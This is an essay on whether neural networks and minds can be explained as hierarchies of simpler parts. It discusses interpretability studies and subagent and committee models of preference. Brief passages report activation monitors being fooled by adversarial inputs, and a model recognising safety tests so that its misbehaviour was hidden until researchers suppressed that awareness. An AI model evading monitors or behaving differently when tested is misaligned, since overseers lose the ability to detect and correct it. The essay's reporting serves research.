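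The evidence from larger models is weaker. Saha and colleagues also report that image models separate content from style and that language models separate grammar from meaning. They based this on which images or sentences had similar activations, and did not test it by disabling parts of the models. In one image model, an image's nearest neighbours along the "style" axes were 16 times as likely to share its style as its nearest neighbours along the "content" axes. When the researchers could only sort neurons into two groups, the ratio was 1.1. So the model stores the two kinds of information in a separable form, but it may still use them together.

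### Dividing a classifier by its classes

Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, ask when a network that sorts inputs into classes can be divided into one component per class, each keeping some of the original network's units. To pass their test, the components together must disagree with the original on at most 10% of the hardest inputs, the fifth on which the original was least decisive. Any two components may share at most half of the units they use between them, and each must leave out at least 30% of the original.

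BERT-small, a small language model, passed when it sorted texts into 14 categories. Its components disagreed with the original model on 5% of the hard inputs, and the largest overlap was 36%. The same model failed with four categories of news, where disagreement reached 21%, and two image-recognition networks also failed. The limit on overlap was essential because one existing method for shrinking networks kept disagreement down to 1% but produced components that overlapped by 99%, in effect 14 copies of the same component.

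Lee and colleagues conclude that this kind of division largely works for language models but is difficult for image models. Their conclusion about language models is too broad, because it rests on one small model that passed the test on one task and failed it on another. The failures are also weak evidence against homuncular explanation, which does not require a separate component for each class. An edge detector that helps to recognise both cats and dogs is an ideal homunculus, with one simple job, but this test counts it as overlap. The test would also miss parts that correspond to directions in activation space, because its components consist of whole units.

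### One behaviour, many circuits

A harder problem is that there may be too many ways to divide a network into parts. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute "exclusive or", which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

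They found 85 circuits that gave perfect answers without the rest of the network. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate. On average, each circuit had about 536 interpretations that fitted its activations, for a total of 45,543.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from two procedures for computing the function. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. The other checks for "A without B" and for "B without A", and outputs 1 if either holds. They found 159 ways of matching these procedures to groups of neurons, and both procedures had perfect matches.

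Some of this abundance comes from a lenient test, which counts any circuit that works alone, even though the whole network may not use it. The 159 matches, however, passed a stricter test. When the researchers changed the activations that supposedly stood for a gate's value, the output changed as the procedure predicted. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one.

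Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that such networks differ drastically from large language models. Training a network on up to four functions at once reduced the number of explanations, which suggests that more demanding tasks allow fewer of them. But when they trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

The experiment undermines the claim to know how a particular network divides the ability into parts, because the researchers looked inside these networks with the field's standard tests and still could not tell. It does not show that the ability cannot be divided, since every one of these explanations is homuncular, with logic gates as its simplest parts.

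### One true decomposition, several or none

Some researchers expect better methods to find the right way to divide a network into parts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* speaks of "carving neural networks at their joints". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* criticises this phrase for assuming that there is a single natural way to divide a network.

The disagreement affects how researchers judge sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to represent the first one's activations as combinations of a few features from a long list. If researchers allow a longer list, one feature often splits into several narrower ones. Those who believe in a true decomposition see this splitting as a defect of the tool. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* defends explanatory pluralism, the view that different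 divisions can be legitimate for different purposes. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which are an animal's real parts. Similarly, the best division of a network for controlling its outputs may differ from the best one for detecting deception.

Pluralism handles feature splitting well, because a feature for dogs and a set of features for dog breeds can both be accurate, just as Lycan's many levels of function can all be real. It has more trouble with the results of Méloux and colleagues, who compared explanations with the same purpose and level of detail. "The network checks that the inputs are not both 1" and "the network looks for A without B" are rival accounts of the same steps. If the two accounts predict different results for some further intervention, researchers can perform it and reject one. If they agree about every possible intervention, it is hard to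 see what would make only one of them true.

A more sceptical view is that networks can carry out the same computation in too many ways for their parts to explain it. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues disabled layers of a language model and found that later layers typically made up for about 70% of the lost effect. In 2024 Bailey and colleagues tested monitors that detect harmful output from a model's activations, and found inputs that still produced the harmful output but made the activations look harmless. After each of more than 70 rounds of retraining the monitor, they found new inputs that fooled it.

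These results are a problem for anyone who identifies a homunculus with one fixed pattern of activity. They are less damaging to homuncular functionalism, since functionalists have always said that different physical states can play the same role. A backup component that takes over when another fails also has a job we can describe. The self-repair does count against near-decomposability, because what one part does depends on whether another part is working. The strategy would fail for a network in which such adjustments were so widespread that no part kept the same job from one situation to the next, but the experiments do not show that they are this widespread.

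### The dispute over complete reverse engineering

At the end of November 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to fully reverse engineer neural networks. Its reasons included superposition, especially across layers, and self-repair, which makes ablation results hard to interpret. Sparse autoencoders also leave part of a model's activity unexplained, and the team saw no sign that this error would go away. The team had predicted that detectors built from sparse features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this proved mostly false. The autoencoders were still good at finding things nobody had thought to look for.

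The team's main example of a better approach came from Anthropic. In safety tests, the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to have stopped misbehaving, but it had become good at recognising tests. Researchers compared a single pair of prompts to find a direction associated with this recognition. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate of misbehaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the team's decision, Nanda (2025) concluded that a simple method had done better than complex ones.

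In Dennett's terms, the researchers used a homunculus without discharging it. They relied on a mental description, "awareness of being tested", and did not need to know what simpler processes produce that awareness. The description is enough for someone who wants to improve a test, but it doesn't explain how the model recognises one.

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the larger goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. He argued that a fix nobody understands may stop working without warning, particularly in future systems that differ from today's. As evidence of progress, he noted that the GPT-2 circuit has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, whereas his team had since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons in total.

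Those smaller circuits come from new models that the team trained to have few connections, so they show that training can produce networks with simple, separable parts, but not that ordinary networks already have them. Gao expects the method to extend to existing models. Even in the new models, neurons picked at random were much harder to understand than those in the chosen circuits. Gao also conceded that every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding.

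One critic replied to Gao that a complete explanation is impossible even for a single question about a large model, because it would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere else in the network that could change the answer. This objection limits how certain an explanation can be, and it also applies to brains and large computer programs. Dennett's strategy can still work, since an explanation can correctly identify the parts that produce a behaviour before anyone has ruled out every exception. The DeepMind team called complete reverse engineering one bet among several, and did not claim that it was impossible or that everyone should abandon it.

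## Models of a mind as a group of smaller agents

Some theorists divide a mind into subagents, which have their own goals or preferences, unlike a circuit that only copies a name. This is a natural way to describe inner conflict, as when someone wants both to finish an essay and to go to bed. But it also risks the homunculus fallacy, because a part that can want things and choose between them already has much of what a theory of the mind should explain.

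Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, avoided this problem in *The Society of Mind* (1986) by using "agent" for a part that needs no mind. In his main example, a child builds a tower of blocks. An agent called Builder turns on three others, which choose a place for the tower, add blocks and check whether it is high enough. Adding a block means finding one, getting it and putting it on top, and these jobs divide further into seeing, grasping and moving. Builder itself only switches other agents on and off, so the knowledge of how to build a tower belongs to the whole group rather than to Builder alone.

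Minsky explained conflict in the same way. Builder competes with Wrecker, which knocks towers down, and both work under an agent for play. The longer they stay deadlocked, the weaker the play agent becomes against rivals such as the agents for eating and sleeping. The child eventually stops playing, without any agent needing to consider whether sleep would be a good idea.

### A robot run by votes

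Sotala (2019), in *Sequence on non-agent and multiagent models of mind*, gives the parts larger roles. The sequence describes the idea that a person is a single agent with beliefs and goals as a "leaky abstraction", a simplification that fails when the details it hides start to affect behaviour. One of its essays, *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model*, describes an imaginary robot whose parts resemble those in Internal Family Systems, a form of psychotherapy that treats a mind as a family of parts.

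The robot's fear model learns which sights and sounds came before past injuries, and raises an alarm when they recur. A manager learns which actions tend to set off the alarm and tries to prevent them. A firefighter tries to stop an alarm that has already started, using whatever worked before. A planner looks for the most rewarding action, and a narrator describes the robot's behaviour as if a single agent had produced it. These parts can't observe one another. They put proposals into a shared workspace, and at each step a lottery picks one, with each proposal's chance proportional to its votes. The robot acts on a proposal only if the proposal stays in the workspace for several steps.

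Suppose that a curious part casts three votes for touching a hot stove and the planner casts two for cooking dinner. Touching the stove wins 60% of the draws, and wins three in a row about 22% of the time. If a manager adds five votes for cooking, touching the stove wins only 30% of the draws, and three in a row less than 3% of the time. The manager has only learned that fewer alarms follow when it votes for dinner, though this can look like an alliance with the planner. Managers can also block a useful task by voting for anything else. The narrator doesn't see the votes, so it may report only that the robot is forgetful.

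Sotala's robot explains procrastination better than it explains thinking. The fear model is close to being discharged, because it only has to associate features of a situation with harm, which animals do through simple conditioning. But the planner reasons about consequences and the narrator composes explanations in words, so most of the intelligence remains in two parts that nobody has broken down further.

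Some people who use the therapy talk to their parts as if they were people with names and beliefs. Taking this literally would repeat the homunculus fallacy. Sotala describes a different experience, of "bodily sensations and shards of desire". He also warns that there is little peer-reviewed evidence for the therapy. One critic objected that learned if-then rules could explain the same behaviour without any parts. Sotala replied that an agent is just a set of rules that is convenient to describe in terms of goals, as when we say a thermostat "wants" a certain temperature. That is a good answer for the fear model, whose rules a programmer could write down, but not yet for the planner.

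### A committee that chooses pizza

The AI researcher John Wentworth came to the idea of subagents through the mathematics of choice. An agent with a mushroom pizza might refuse to swap it for anchovy, but also refuse to swap anchovy for mushroom if it had the anchovy instead. Its preferences are incomplete, meaning that for some pairs of options it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. An indifferent agent would be willing to swap either way.

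In 2019 Wentworth proposed modeling such an agent as a committee whose members can each veto a trade. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) illustrates the idea with two people, John and David, who have to share a pizza and who give higher numbers to the toppings they like more.

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
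| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to mushroom. From outside, the pair behaves like an agent that keeps whichever it already has.

No list that gives each topping one number could describe the pair's choices. They have no preference between mushroom and anchovy, so those two toppings would need the same number. The same is true of anchovy and pepperoni, because John wants pepperoni and David wants anchovy. Mushroom and pepperoni would then have the same number too, but John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

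This model explains incomplete preferences in terms of parts whose own preferences are complete, so the explanation isn't circular. But it doesn't explain the ability to choose, because each member can already compare any two pizzas. By the usual standards, each member is even more rational than the pair. This hardly matters for pizzas, since a member needs only a list of five numbers and a comparer like those in the knockout tournament. But a person's subagents would have to compare careers and friendships, and working out where those might lead could take as much intelligence as the whole person has.

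Wentworth also argued that a committee of this kind can represent any unexploitable system with incomplete preferences. The more systems a committee can represent, the less we can infer about what is inside a particular mind from the fact that a committee fits its choices. A machine with a list of forbidden swaps would make the same choices as John and David without containing any subagents.

### Whether the committee would stay divided

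Wentworth later withdrew part of the argument, because the members of such a committee could do better by making a contract. In an invented example, John and David are offered one swap of pizza toppings each evening. On 20 evenings they have mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and on 40 they have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. If both keep their vetoes, they refuse every swap. Under the contract, John stops vetoing the swaps to anchovy, and a single coin toss decides whether David stops vetoing the swaps to pepperoni.

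| | Mushroom evenings | Anchovy evenings | Pepperoni evenings | John's total | David's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 20 | 40 | 0 | 80 | 140 |
| Contract, on average | 0 | 40 | 20 | 100 | 160 |

The average number of anchovy evenings stays the same, and both are better off because pepperoni replaces mushroom. After the coin toss, a single ranking can describe the pair. It puts pepperoni above anchovy if David gave up the veto, and can treat the two toppings as tied if he didn't. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that subagents have a reason to make contracts until they act like a single agent. They acknowledge that this may fail if the subagents expect different offers or can't agree on terms.

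Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, argues that an agent can avoid such losses without completing its preferences. It can look ahead and reject any plan that leads to a worse result than another available plan. Suppose the agent has mushroom and knows it can swap this for anchovy and then swap the anchovy for pepperoni. It accepts the anchovy, because it prefers pepperoni to the mushroom it would otherwise keep. It may then stop or swap again, because it has no preference between anchovy and pepperoni.

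Petersen argues that the agent can settle on anchovy without acquiring a new preference, and compares it to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, but this doesn't mean that it preferred the hay. The dispute matters for AI safety because the philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed giving AI systems incomplete preferences so that they won't resist shutdown.

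Petersen's rule protects a single agent more easily than a committee, whose members would still need to bargain. John, for example, would veto the move from mushroom to anchovy unless David promised to accept pepperoni afterwards. Dennett's adders and comparers don't raise this problem, because their functions are fixed. A theorist who explains a mind by subagents clever enough to make contracts also has to explain why those subagents remain separate.

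### Whether the parts must be simpler

Figdor rejects the requirement that parts be simpler than the whole and have different abilities from it. Physicists commit no fallacy when they say that a piano string and its molecules both vibrate, or that planets and atomic nuclei both rotate. We know what rotation is from spinning tops and dancers, and we use equations to determine what counts as rotating at any size.

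Figdor argues that psychology now has equations that can play this role. One example is the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978 for decisions between two options. Suppose someone has to say whether a blurred picture shows a house or a face. Each bit of evidence pushes a running total up or down, and the person answers when the total reaches an upper or lower limit.

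In a simple version, the total starts at 0 and the limits are *a* and −*a*. The total drifts towards the correct limit at an average speed *v*, with random noise of strength *s*. The probability of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^(−2av/s²)), and the average decision time is (a/v) × tanh(av/s²). If *a*, *v* and *s* are all 1, the answer is correct 88% of the time and takes 0.76 time units on average. Doubling *a* raises accuracy to 98% but makes decisions take about two and a half times as long. People show a similar trade-off when experimenters ask them to be quick or careful.

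Researchers have also used the model to study how a genetic flaw affects decisions in fruit flies. Nobody could know beforehand that the model would suit flies, so Figdor regards applying it to them as a real test of whether flies make decisions in the same sense as people. Scientists could test parts of a brain in the same way.

Figdor's examples show that a whole and its parts can share an ability, but not always that the sharing explains anything. A planet turns because the material that formed it was already turning, not because its nuclei spin. The decision model also supports Dennett's view as much as Figdor's, since it describes deciding as adding up evidence until the total reaches a threshold, which requires no intelligence. If a neuron works this way, we can say that it "decides" and also explain what it does without using the word.

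Figdor accepts that the explanation remains incomplete until someone shows what mechanism produces the ability at each level. But on Figdor's view, the explanation can keep mental terms, and the abilities don't have to become simpler at every step.

Figdor also argues that Dennett's reply to Bennett and Hacker, that parts have mental abilities in a diluted form, could make homuncular functionalism impossible to refute. Whenever scientists attribute memory to a part, Dennett can say that it isn't real memory. Dennett's defenders can answer by specifying in advance which abilities a part lacks, so that an experiment could prove them wrong. For example, they could say that John's subagent can rank pizzas and veto swaps but can't acquire new tastes or foresee a mushroom shortage.

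Some AI researchers want a single theory of agents at every level. In *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), Jan Kulveit argues that game theory describes well how agents interact, but that no comparable mathematics describes how they form a larger agent, as people form a company. Richard Ngo's *Towards a Scale-Free Theory of Intelligent Agency* (2025) looks for principles that apply to agents of any size, including coalitions of smaller agents. Such a theory could explain how conflicting goals combine, but without an account of the smallest agents, it would not explain how anything comes to have goals.

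### Neurons that compete

Dennett came to think he had made neurons too simple. In the 2008 essay, he regretted calling the parts of a mind a "committee", which suggested an orderly bureaucracy, and comparing neurons to machines, which suggested computer components. A computer supplies all its circuits with power and shares out processing time in an orderly way. Neurons need energy and raw materials, and Dennett believed they compete for these by gaining influence in their networks. He did not think they were conscious, remarking that "if individual neurons are conscious then so is athlete's foot". But he concluded that he had stopped dividing the mind at least one step too early.

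In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), Dennett located the mindless parts inside the neuron, among its motor proteins and other molecular machinery. Gessell and De Brigard give biological reasons to think neurons are more than switches. Besides firing, they exchange signals through direct physical links and release chemicals that affect whole circuits. A single neuron may also carry signals about more than one stimulus.

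But Gessell and De Brigard think this revision causes a problem for Dennett's method. Psychologists who divide memory from the top down expect to find parts such as encoders and retrievers. Neuroscientists who start with what neurons need and predict may group them differently. They might find a network that predicts a property missing from the psychologists' account of remembering. The two hierarchies would then not match, and researchers who recorded the network's activity during a memory test would not know which one to use to interpret it.

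Such a mismatch is possible, but a part's goals can differ from its job without causing one. A postal clerk may work for the wages, but an explanation of how letters reach the right address doesn't mention them. Each little man in Block's hollow head can think about something else while following his one rule. Dennett's method requires the jobs to be simple, but the workers can be complex. The objection would be much stronger if competition made neurons change jobs so often that no top-down description stayed true, but Gessell and De Brigard do not show that this happens.

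The units of a language model don't have to compete for food, so Dennett's reason for dividing the neuron further does not apply to them. They only do arithmetic, so any subagents in a language model must exist at a higher level.

### Looking for subagents in a language model

When several language models work together by exchanging messages, each is clearly a separate part of a larger system, and an engineer can disconnect any of them. But each may be nearly as capable as the whole group, so dividing the group into models explains how they share the work without explaining how any one of them performs its tasks.

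A single model can also portray several characters, much as a novelist can. When it writes an argument between a cautious doctor and an impatient one, the same components may produce both voices, so the voices alone are not evidence that the network contains two agents.

In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), Junsol Kim and colleagues examined the reasoning that models such as DeepSeek-R1 write out before they answer. They found more questioning, disagreement and shifts of perspective in it than in the output of ordinary chat models. Strengthening an internal feature associated with surprise in conversation also roughly doubled one model's accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle.

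The experiment suggests that a model can reason better by arguing with itself. The written reasoning resembles the workspace in Sotala's robot, because the model reads what it has written and an objection can change what it writes next. But a voice that appears for two sentences need not have lasting preferences. Each voice can also draw on the abilities of the whole network, so debate between the voices may explain why the model's reasoning improves but not why it could reason at all.

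Evidence of subagents would have to come from interventions inside the network. Suppose a model, like the pizza agent, does not swap mushroom for anchovy or anchovy for mushroom. If two subagents with vetoes cause this, disabling one should allow only the first swap, and disabling the other should allow only the second.

| Intervention | Offer to swap mushroom for anchovy | Offer to swap anchovy for mushroom |
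|---|---|---|
| None | Refuses | Refuses |
| Disable the part that prefers mushroom | Accepts | Refuses |
| Disable the part that prefers anchovy | Refuses | Accepts |

If a single rule makes the model keep what it has, disabling that rule should affect both refusals. This test follows from Wentworth and Lorell's model, though they do not propose it. It applies the neuroscientists' double dissociation to preferences instead of abilities.

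A model could pass this test and still have only two fixed biases. Researchers can describe how the negative name movers in GPT-2 Small lower the score of a name without saying that they want anything. A subagent should keep the same preference in unfamiliar situations and find new ways to satisfy it when the old ones stop working. If one part of a model pursued mushrooms by trading in one situation and by persuasion in another, describing it as having a goal would help researchers predict what it would do next, but they would still have to explain how simpler parts made it so resourceful.
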